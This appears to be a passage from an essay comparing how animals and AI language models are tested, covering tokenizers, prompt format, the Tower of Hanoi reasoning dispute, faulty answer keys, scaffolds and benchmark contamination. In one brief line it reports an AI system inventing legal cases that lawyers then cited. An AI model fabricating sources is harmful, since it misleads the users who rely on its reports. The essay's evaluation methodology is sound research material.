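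The pattern of errors can distinguish between explanations that predict the same total score. Suppose an ape foresees both outcomes at the fork but finds the posture tiring. It should cover both exits early in a session and lower one hand later. An ape that treats its guess as a fact should instead switch sides after a miss, however rested it is. Bastos and Taylor call this approach signature testing. In one of their examples, pigeons learned to order sets of one to three shapes and could then order sets of up to nine. The birds were quicker and more accurate when the numbers were further apart, as expected if they placed quantities on a scale.

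A signature can also be a difference in performance between two tasks. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites evidence that monkeys and other non-human primates, but not pigeons, learn visual categories faster when a single feature defines them. Poor motivation should make pigeons slower at learning every kind of category, but it is a less obvious explanation for why they learn no faster when they can ignore all features but one.

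Failures on several tests are stronger evidence that an animal lacks an ability when the tests have different demands. If an ape fails with its hands under pipes, with ropes, with cups and on a screen, no single obstacle is likely to explain all four failures, so they are closer to being independent. But the tests must measure the same ability. When 200 pheasant chicks took three foraging tests, those that did well on one did not consistently do well on the others, and dogs' scores on different tests of self-restraint do not agree either.

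Bastos and Taylor also recommend Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish evidence that animals perform at chance from inconclusive data. This helps establish premise 2, that the animals failed, but not premise 1.

Agreement among studies is also hard to judge if failures are never published. Thomas reports that a journal rejected his study of the rats for reasons unrelated to its methods, and that the editor and a reviewer both mentioned the negative result.

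## What a natural test would be for an AI system

Critics can call a plastic pipe unnatural for chimpanzees by comparing it with the forests where chimpanzees evolved, but a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has no habitat. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then train it further, often by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. People then use it for whatever they like. A natural test could therefore resemble the data the model learned from, suit the way it takes in and produces information, or resemble the work people give it.

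### The training data as a habitat

Training shapes a model's abilities somewhat as evolution shapes an animal's. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) therefore recommends judging language models by the problem they were trained to solve, predicting text, rather than as if they were people. On this view, a model should do better when the correct answer is likely text.

One simple cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says. Yet McCoy and colleagues report that GPT-4, a 2023 model, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering do much better, but they still do better when the answer is likely.

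This explains the errors well, but it doesn't mean that a likely sentence makes a better test. A model can partly guess a likely sentence, and by this standard the most natural question is one whose answer was in the training data. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem with the best-known false-belief tests, which were probably in many models' training text. The risk of a false positive rises as a test more closely resembles the training data.

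### A form the model can read

The second candidate concerns how the subject receives the problem and gives its answer. It is closer to what Warren and colleagues did when they mounted a tube on bars that chimpanzees already gripped every day.

A program called a tokenizer splits text into chunks called tokens and replaces each with a number, so a language model receives numbers rather than letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) uses this to explain why models until recently could not count the r's in "strawberry". Tokenizers also differ between models. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini, so the same question tests the two models slightly differently.

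Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat the tokenizer as a background condition of the test rather than part of the model. One of their reasons is that a model can sometimes do better when researchers split the text into tokens differently. If so, some failures are due to the tokenizer, much as some of the apes' failures were due to the pipe.

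A more suitable form can also change the problem. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People see colours, but models usually get rows of digits, with 8 for light blue, because they have done much worse with pictures. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of a 2025 lecture. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Google's Gemini produced a rule about the numerical properties of the digits, a mistake nobody looking at the colours could have made.

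### The work people give it

Harding and Sharadin define ecological validity for AI as the similarity between the test and the conditions in which people will use the model. If a model will mostly sort reviews of romantic comedies into favourable and unfavourable, a good test should contain mostly such reviews.

Suppose the model gets 95 per cent of romantic-comedy reviews right and 70 per cent of documentary reviews. On a site where four in five reviews are of romantic comedies and the rest are of documentaries, it will be right 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent of the time. On a site with equal numbers of each, it will be right 82.5 per cent of the time. Like the ecological validity of Brunswik's cues, the score depends on the environment as well as the model.

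This candidate fits the definition in section 1 most literally, since it concerns where the subject normally uses the ability. It works best for a model with one job, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its users keep finding more. Harding and Sharadin also point out that a test built around one use gives evidence only of a more specific ability. For example, a good score on romantic comedies is weak evidence that the model can judge the tone of a letter of complaint.

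### Letters, exams and other hard cases

The candidates often disagree about the same test:

| Test | Resembles the training data | Suits the model's input | Resembles its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the r's in "strawberry" | Partly | No | Rarely |
| A well-known exam question | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| A new ARC puzzle shown as a picture | No | Poorly | Rarely |
| Sorting reviews for a film site | Yes | Yes | Yes, for that site |

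Whether the "strawberry" question is a fair test depends on which ability it is meant to measure. If that ability is counting, recovering the letters from the chunks is an auxiliary demand, which an evaluator can remove by typing the word with a space between the letters. If the test is meant to measure knowledge of spelling, recovering the letters is the ability itself. Someone who wants help with crosswords needs the right number, regardless of why the system might get it wrong.

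The chunks may also explain less about counting errors than people assume. *CharBench* (2025), a large benchmark of such tasks, found that how a tokenizer cut a word was only weakly related to whether models counted its letters correctly. The word's length and the number of letters to count mattered more. Chunks did matter when models had to say where a letter was, since models did worse when the letter was inside a longer token. These results weaken the case that chunks cause counting errors, but they don't refute it. Every word reached the models in chunks, so comparing words would not reveal a handicap that affected them all equally.

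A model can easily read an exam question and has probably seen many like it, but few users will ever ask one. Someone preparing a court case needs to find real precedents, and a multiple-choice law exam doesn't test that. In 2025, a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

The second candidate is the most useful for deciding whether a failure is a false negative, because a form the model can't read well is clearly an auxiliary demand. The third matters more to someone deciding whether to use the model. The first is better for predicting errors than for setting a standard.

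### Anthropocentric bias

Even with a suitable interface, people who test AI can misjudge a result by assuming it means what it would mean in a person. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two forms of this mistake in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. One of the two, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model that fails a test of an ability always lacks that ability. They complain that researchers use the distinction between competence and performance mostly to discount models' successes and seldom to question their failures.

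They name three kinds of obstacle. The first is an auxiliary task demand, such as having to state a judgement about grammar when the test is meant to measure sensitivity to grammar. The second is a limit on computation. A model that must answer at once is like a student doing long division without paper, and many models solve harder problems if they can first write out intermediate steps. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can instead repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. They tested it on a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the missing word, and after more it favoured "glow sticks".

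The third obstacle, mechanistic interference, has no close parallel in the ape experiments. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small model on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 can equal 2. They examined its internal workings and found that it had developed a general method while memorised answers were still spoiling its results on new sums. Its score on new sums improved only when the memorised answers faded during further training. This is unusually good evidence of a hidden ability, because the researchers observed the method directly instead of inferring it from a later success.

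The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful strategy because it is not the human one. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that adds by a method people don't use. They argue that the model can add if its method is general enough to work for any numbers. A model that relies on a giant table of memorised sums can't add, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

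*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) stresses the opposite danger. Very different systems can produce the same answers, so good answers alone do not show that a system has a competence in the human or biological sense. This is true, but it conflicts with Millière and Rathkopf less than it seems to, because they don't rely on answers alone either. Claiming that a model adds *as people do* requires evidence about its method, while claiming only that it can add requires evidence that the method is general.

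### Whether models have a capacity behind their performance

"The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical, but most readers get lost in it. With time and a pencil they can work it out, which suggests that they know the grammar but ran out of memory. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance accounts for this gap. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that the distinction doesn't carry over to current language models, because there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how they handle such sentences. If so, a model has no hidden competence beyond its performance, and borrowing the idea from psychology only excuses the model's errors.

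The results with longer reasoning are a fair reply to the general form of this objection, because the same model, with the same training, can fail a mathematics problem when allowed only brief reasoning and solve it when allowed more. These results come from other tasks, so they do not answer the narrower point about grammar.

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as what a system can compute "under ideal conditions", but nobody has settled the harder question of which conditions are ideal for a model. An evaluator can add instructions, worked examples, a calculator or a program that checks the answer, until at some point the help supplies the ability. Harding and Sharadin's definition, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", also needs a limit on how much help is allowed. Van Duijn and colleagues add that a model combined with its tools may have an ability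 that the model alone lacks, so the evaluator has to say which of the two is being tested.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a way to measure part of this by comparing how often a model succeeds at a task with no help, with correct results from the earlier steps, and with false ones. If a model answers 40 per cent of questions about a chart, but 85 per cent when given the figures from the chart, most of its errors come from reading the chart rather than reasoning about the figures. As with the double tube, the comparison removes one demand and keeps the rest. But it covers only the steps the evaluator thought to list, so the problem Macphail's critics saw remains.

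Millière and Rathkopf propose looking inside the model for the cause of the failure. They admit that this can also mislead researchers, who may find a mechanism that contributes little to what the model does. Outsiders also seldom have the access needed to examine the most capable models this way.

### The case against human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to stop giving AI systems human tests and to develop tests made for AI. They compare using human tests on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean the robot is dead. The comparison is a reason not to read too much into an AI system's failures on human tests, as well as its successes.

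Their argument rests on how psychologists build tests. In a simple model of a personality questionnaire, a person's answer to question *i* is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait, such as extraversion, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on it, αᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. Psychologists estimate these values from the answers of a particular population. The test measures the same thing in another group only if people with equal amounts of the trait give the same spread of answers in both groups, a property called measurement invariance. Nobody can assume this for a language model.

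A human-looking score on a personality questionnaire may mean nothing if the model gives the same answer whatever the item says. Suppose a model always answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. It strongly agrees that it is talkative, which scores 5, and that it is quiet, which scores 1 because that item is reverse-scored. The average is 3, close to that of many people, but it reflects only the model's habit of answering 5.

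This argument is convincing for personality tests but less so for tests with right answers, because a correct solution to an equation is correct whatever produced it. It does apply to those tests when someone treats the score as a measure of general intelligence or fitness for a job. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but they also list what a proper AI test still lacks, including an agreed definition of the population. Thousands of public models descend from a few originals, and it is unclear whether one model counts as one individual or many.

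### Human tests with better controls

Ying and colleagues would still compare AI systems with people, but properly, at least when testing whether a system is human-*like*. A human-level system gets as many answers right as people do, whereas a human-like one also reproduces their doubts, disagreements and mistakes. They first recommend collecting answers from actual people, which benchmark designers often fail to do. When they gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, the participants agreed with the official answer 69.7 per cent of the time on average. On whether a remark was supportive, they agreed with it 45 per cent of the time, less often than a coin toss would, so a model that answered as most people do would have lost marks.

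They also recommend comparing models with the whole spread of human answers, recording how sure each person is, starting from a theory of the ability, and using richer and more natural tasks. They add that a task that is natural for people may not be natural for an AI system.

Mitchell's six principles, which Mitchell also described in a 2026 article in *AI Magazine*, come from research on babies and animals. Mitchell advises researchers to watch for their own human-centred assumptions, test rival explanations with controls, vary the questions, investigate how the system reaches its answers, separate competence from performance, and study errors. To illustrate rival explanations, Mitchell cites a 2007 experiment in which babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Other researchers noticed that the climber bounced at the top only after being helped.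 When it bounced in both scenes, the preference disappeared. The original team disputed this, and a 2024 replication across 37 laboratories found no preference.

This position has the best record, since researchers used the same method to expose Clever Hans and improve the tests of apes. Ying and colleagues also concede much of what Sühr and colleagues want, agreeing that a human ability may not divide into the same parts in a machine and that researchers have to check before they call a model human-like.

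### Unfamiliar on purpose

François Chollet, who created ARC, rejects the idea that a test of intelligence should be familiar. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it started with, how much experience it has had and how hard the new tasks are. Suppose one student scores 90 on a new kind of puzzle after a thousand practice problems and another scores 85 after five. The first student is better at the puzzle, but by Chollet's definition the second is probably more intelligent.

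This view has the advantage of dealing directly with memorisation. Enough training can produce a high score on any known test, so a familiar test cannot distinguish a system that learns quickly from one that has had a lot of training. Redshaw and Suddendorf cared about the first trial at the fork for much the same reason. Chollet also tried to make the comparison with people fair by building ARC on knowledge he considers close to innate in humans, such as that objects persist, some groups are larger than others, and shapes can be symmetrical.

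A test can pose unfamiliar problems in a familiar format, however. An ARC puzzle can be new to a model whether it is presented as digits or as a picture, and if the model misreads the picture, the result is weak evidence of how well it learns. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes a different objection, that ARC tests reasoning about visual patterns, whereas science and mathematics depend on concepts that people put into words. *PotARCin* (2026) keeps the puzzles but also requires a model that has produced the right grid to use the same rule in other ways, because a model can produce a correct grid without fully understanding the rule.

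Whether a task is novel also depends on what the subject has encountered before. A puzzle that no person has seen may closely resemble thousands that a developer generated for training, and outsiders can rarely check whether it does.

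## AI failures that came from the format of the test

Researchers can give a language model the same problem twice, changing one feature of the format, without the practice effects they would have to worry about with an ape. Children who were given the double tube before the fork may have carried a habit from one to the other, but a model tested in separate conversations normally carries nothing over. This makes it fairly easy to check whether a failure came from the format. Researchers have now checked a number of well-known failures, with mixed results.

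### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers who can see these probabilities can test the model's grammar without asking it a question. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If researchers instead show the model the phrase and ask which word should come next, it may fail because it mishandles the question.

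Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing six language models, asking them questions about language and reading the probabilities they assigned to text. Reading the probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's wrong answer to a question about grammar is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammar.

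*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) examined which models' scores drop most when a test is more demanding. The study covered 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It compared asking a model a question with reading the model's probabilities directly, and having a model write out an answer with checking which of several given answers it rated most probable. The second method in each pair is less demanding and usually gave higher scores. The gap tended to be smaller for larger models, much as extra demands affect older children less than younger ones. In one model tested at several points during training, the less demanding method also revealed abilities earlier.

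One test shows how an easier format can make a model look more capable than it is. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. On problems like this, the small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, which counted as a success. But they gave a much higher probability to answers that were neither, so a model could pass even though it would have written something else.

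*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) found that asking a model a question can reveal more ability than reading its probabilities, although for a few years the natural advice had been to read the probabilities whenever possible. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of sentences that differed only in emphasis, such as "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" (she did nothing else yesterday) and "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY" (she swam on no other day). Each pair had a context that made one sentence better, and Pasternak marked the emphasis in eight ways, such as capitals and bold type. All 17 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, beat chance when Pasternak read their probabilities, and the small ones did much worse when asked to choose the better sentence. But the best score of all came from asking Google's Gemma 4 31B, which chose correctly 95.3 per cent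 of the time, far more often than its probabilities alone would have suggested.

Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom emphasise a word unprompted, so they give both sentences a low probability, which blurs the difference between them. When a model is asked to compare the sentences, both are already in its prompt, so it matters less how likely the model was to write them. If this is right, stranger markings should reduce accuracy more when it is measured from the probabilities than when the model is asked. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols around the stressed word. Accuracy fell under both methods, but it generally fell further for the probabilities. Asking the model was now significantly more accurate than reading the probabilities in twelve comparisons, up from five.

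This is the kind of prediction that anyone who blames the format should make (see section 7). It also shows that reading probabilities has its own auxiliary demand, since it works best on sentences the model might plausibly write. The wording of the question matters too. Models did better when they saw both sentences together than when they answered yes or no about each one. With the random symbols, their yes-or-no answers were hardly better than guesses.

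Testers often have to question a model because they can't obtain its probabilities directly. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting researchers obtain arbitrary probabilities from one of its models, and companies still commonly withhold them from outsiders. Pasternak's results suggest that this matters less for testing large models, which can handle such questions, than for testing small ones.

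### One verb in a false-belief test

A change of format can also raise a score without revealing any ability. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 open models 192 versions of a false-belief test. In each story, one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. In half of the versions, the first character is away during the move and so has a false belief about where the object is, while in the other half the first character watches and has a true belief. The model then completes a sentence about where the first character "goes to get" the object or "thinks" it is. The researchers counted the place the model gave the higher probability as its answer, so no model could fail by misunderstanding a question.

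The table shows the share of correct answers for two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, before the training that turns it into an assistant. The last column is the average of the two halves. Guessing would give 50 per cent throughout.

| Model and wording | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, "goes to get" | 54% | 90% | 72% |
| 13 billion parameters, "thinks" | 94% | 19% | 56% |
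| 32 billion parameters, "goes to get" | 83% | 75% | 79% |
| 32 billion parameters, "thinks" | 98% | 35% | 67% |

With "thinks", the smaller model mostly picks the place where the object isn't, even when the character has just watched it being moved. That choice is correct in the false-belief half, so someone who ran only that half would wrongly conclude that "thinks" revealed an ability that "goes to get" had hidden. Over the whole test, both models do worse with "thinks" than with "goes to get".

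Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from ordinary usage. People tend to say "Alex thinks the shop is open" when they doubt it, and "knows" when they don't. To test the idea, the researchers measured how the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model differed between the two wordings. They added this difference to the model's activity as it processed a "goes to get" story. Its false-belief answers improved and its true-belief answers got worse, as if the sentence had contained "thinks".

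The same influence can affect people, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues do not rule out that the models also reason about beliefs. But an evaluator looking for hidden abilities should be wary of a gain that appears in only half of a balanced test.

### Practice for people, none for models

AI researchers have sometimes given people advantages over models, much like those the children in Section 5 had over apes. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while a model gets only the test item.

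Andrew Lampinen examined one such comparison in 2024. Models had seemed to handle nested sentences, like the one in section 8 about the mouse, the cat and the dog, less reliably than people, but only the people had received instructions and training beforehand. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, they did better than the people had.

The examples in the prompt probably clarified the task for the model rather than teaching it the grammar of nested clauses. Examples can also teach, which is an old worry about training apes, but the objection is weak here because the prompt contained much less than the people's training. It is also hard to see how a few sentences could teach a model this grammar if its original training had not.

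A model may also recall a fact when asked in one direction but not in the other. Some models could name a celebrity's parent but, given the parent, could not name the celebrity. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models reverse the relation without difficulty when the prompt contains the facts. The failure therefore comes from how a model stores what it learned in training, and not, as critics had thought, from a failure to understand that such a relation can be read both ways. A user who asks for the name still doesn't get it, so the failure is a false negative only if the test is meant to measure logic rather than recall.

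### Apple's tower

The best-known recent argument about format began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be enlarged one piece at a time without changing the rules. Each model solved almost none of the puzzles beyond a certain size. Shortly before that point, the models began to write less working as the puzzles grew, although they were well under their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental limits.

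One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs, the largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, one first moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then the largest disc, and then the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. A single disc needs 1 move, two need 3, three need 7, and in general *n* discs need

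2ⁿ − 1

moves. Fifteen discs need 32,767.

The models had to write out every move, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the two main model families. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. The table uses this estimate, and its last column gives the chance that a solver with 99.9 per cent accuracy on each move writes a perfect list.

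| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically none |

The list of moves for 13 or more discs exceeds the limit, so failures at those sizes show nothing about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes. But the models began to fail at seven or eight discs, where the list takes up only a few per cent of the limit.

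Lawsen also attributed the earlier failures to some models stopping on purpose before the end. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", and an automatic grader counts this as a failure to solve the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves with about ten discs. If the models had only stopped early, the moves they listed would have been correct.

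A small, constant error rate also can't explain the pattern. A solver that makes a mistake on average once in 40 moves would complete the 31 moves of the five-disc puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the tested models, solved it almost every time. The error rate seems to have risen as the tower grew. That is a real weakness, although marking the whole list wrong for one bad move made the decline look more sudden.

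Lawsen also changed the format by asking models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is a different task, so success on it doesn't necessarily mean the original result was a false negative. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a standard exercise, so they surely appear many times in the training data. Writing one shows that a model knows the method, whereas the original test required it to carry out the method hundreds of times in a row.

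Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point with a student who complains about having to integrate by hand when software can do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because a student who could write the software would have shown a good deal of understanding. A more useful result of theirs is that the models failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included the method. Evidence from both sides therefore suggests that the models knew, or had been told, what to do but could not keep doing it accurately. The two sides disagree about whether that is a failure of reasoning.

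*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) kept the original Tower of Hanoi task but split the solution across several answers. The researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for only the next few moves, and then repeated this from the new position. Each answer was short enough that the output limit no longer mattered, but the model still ran into trouble at around eight discs. It had to get just as many moves right in total, and the researchers ran only ten trials for each size. Still, this is decent evidence that the output limit was not the main cause of the original failures.

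All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their trouble with eight discs is no guide to what newer ones can do.

### A boat that was too small

Another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, is open to a much stronger objection. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues increased the number of pairs but used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with such a boat for six or more pairs. The models were still given zero for failing to solve those puzzles.

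Shojaee and colleagues have removed these puzzles too. They explain that from six pairs on, the best boat size "fundamentally changes the problem structure", which is an odd description because the puzzles have no solution. Their better reply is that most of their models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 crossings.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, but often failed with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

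If the boat holds four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the other 99 pairs across one at a time. That takes 197 crossings, 99 over and 98 back, but the solver only repeats the same step, and nobody is ever separated from their own agent. If the boat holds only three, two pairs can't travel together, so the solver has to split pairs up and check both banks after every crossing. A chart of scores against the number of pairs would be misleading, because the largest puzzle is one of the easiest.

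The rerun also weakens the reply about three pairs. That puzzle uses a two-person boat, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that their model had little trouble with boats of that size, so the early failure was apparently a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general. The failures with four and five pairs are harder to blame on the format, because those puzzles are solvable, their answers are short, and the same model produced a much longer answer under the same rules.

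### Right answers marked wrong

In the river-crossing puzzle, six pairs could not cross in a boat that held three. A model that said so would have scored zero, because the grading program replayed the moves and checked whether everyone had reached the other bank. It could not give credit for any other kind of correct answer.

In Blocks World, another of Apple's puzzles, the prompt asked for the shortest way to rearrange stacks of blocks, but the grader accepted any way that worked. Lawsen notes that the shortest solution can be extremely hard to find, while a fairly short one is easy. A model that followed the instructions therefore took on a harder task than the one it was scored on, much as some of the adults in section 5 lost marks for being careful.

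Sometimes the answer key is wrong. On the benchmark of supportive remarks mentioned in Section 8, people agreed with the official answers less often than random guessing would. One item, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," is labeled unsupportive. When Ying and colleagues asked people to rate how supportive it was from 0 to 100, the average was 69.4. Such a question may have no single right answer, but there is little reason to treat "unsupportive" as correct.

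The format of a test can also make correct answers count as failures in subjects where answers are right or wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software, scores a model's fix by running tests that the model does not see. If those tests require something that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, a fix that works will fail. OpenAI audited the benchmark in 2026 and found correct fixes that the tests had rejected. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), a benchmark of unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues found that several answers first marked wrong were right, and that the model had found errors in the human solutions.

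Errors in the answer key lower the best models' scores the most. Suppose 6 of 100 questions have a wrong official answer. A model that can solve 30 per cent of the questions loses about 2 points, because it would have got most of those 6 wrong anyway. A perfect model loses all 6 and scores 94. A model that scores 96 must have matched at least 2 of the wrong answers, perhaps because the key was in its training data.

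Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise the score but never lower it. A fair audit would also recheck a sample of the answers marked right, because a model can reach a correct result by a faulty argument, and a code fix can pass every test and still break something that no test covers.

### The software around the model

A language model by itself only produces text. To play a game or repair a program, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its output to tools, returns the results and often keeps notes. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a simple scaffold for the Tower of Hanoi. The model calls one tool to move one disc from one peg to another and a second tool to end the game when it has finished, so it no longer has to produce thousands of moves as a single list.

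Scaffolds can make a large difference to how well a model performs. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on hints. Models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once a scaffold made them reason explicitly and verify their moves.

A more elaborate scaffold is not always better. Besides the step-by-step version of the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried one in which two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory. The pair began to struggle with only four discs. In most trials it made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without finishing. Had the researchers tried only this scaffold, they would have greatly underestimated the model.

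It is harder to tell how much of a success is due to the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles in section 8, is one example. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so part of the task is to work out what each game is about. A scaffold that stores earlier positions and shows them to the model removes a demand on memory, and seems as fair as giving a person a notepad. But if someone wrote the scaffold after studying the games, it may contain part of what the player is supposed to discover.

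One way to tell whether the scaffold removes an obstacle or supplies answers is to test it on games its author has never seen. If the scores hold up, it was probably removing an obstacle, and if they fall back to the bare model's level, it was probably supplying answers. Until someone has done this, it makes sense to publish scores both with and without the scaffold.

### How hard the testers tried

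Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a system's best performance. It includes giving the system better prompts and tools, more time to reason, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. A low score may reflect only too little elicitation.

Even a setting that has little to do with a model's knowledge can affect its score. A model normally picks each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones, but when a setting called temperature is zero, it always takes the most probable token. Critics had suspected that random picks were spoiling the long lists of moves, so Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. The model did worse. It failed at eight discs, where it had solved 18.2 per cent of the puzzles with random picks, and in Blocks World it collapsed at 4 blocks instead of 30. An evaluator who had tested it only at temperature zero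 would have reported a limit of 4 blocks and might have called it a limit on planning.

Repeated attempts help too. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

or 93 per cent. Whether this counts as an ability depends on whether someone can pick out the right attempt. For the Tower of Hanoi, a simple program can do so. For legal advice, a client with 25 different letters may be worse off than a client with one.

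Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models more fairly with their ordinary counterparts by letting both use the same number of tokens. A reasoning model writes far more text per attempt, so they gave the ordinary version more attempts. On MATH-500, an established set of mathematics problems, the ordinary versions then did about as well, so the reasoning models' advantage there had come mostly from using more tokens. On newer competition problems, the reasoning versions kept a lead.

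More reasoning does not always help, however. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones.

Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, have to treat a low score as a lower bound. If a model completes 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, it can do at least that much, provided the successes are genuine. The score does not show what the same model would do with a better scaffold, ten times as much computing power or a user who has spent a month learning how to prompt it.

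Unequal elicitation also distorts comparisons between models. A developer may spend weeks finding the best prompts and tools for its own model but test a competitor's model with the default settings. Part of the difference in scores then comes from the developer's extra effort, just as some differences between apes and children came partly from testing the apes through mesh.

But an evaluator who can always blame poor elicitation is in the same position as the defenders of the goldfish in section 7. Some failures are harder to blame on elicitation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, still had trouble with eight discs after a change that should have helped.

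## Artificial tests that overstate AI, and what realistic tests add

An unsuitable test can also make an AI system look more capable than it is. Clever Hans, the horse in section 7, answered sums correctly without being able to add, and a language model can likewise pass a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

The simplest reason a test overstates ability is that the model's training data included the answers. Developers train models on internet text, which includes published benchmarks. If a model has memorised the answers to 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions and can work out 60 per cent of the rest, it scores 30 + 42 = 72, but it would get only about 60 per cent of new questions right.

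Something like this probably happened with GSM8K, a benchmark of word problems in school arithmetic. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, report that scores dropped significantly when researchers used new questions of the same kind. They think such contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. To guard against it, a benchmark's designers can keep some questions secret, or plant a unique string of characters in the files so that developers can find them and leave them out of the training data. A benchmark can also become less informative without any leak, because developers keep the techniques that raise its score, and their methods gradually come to suit that benchmark in particular.

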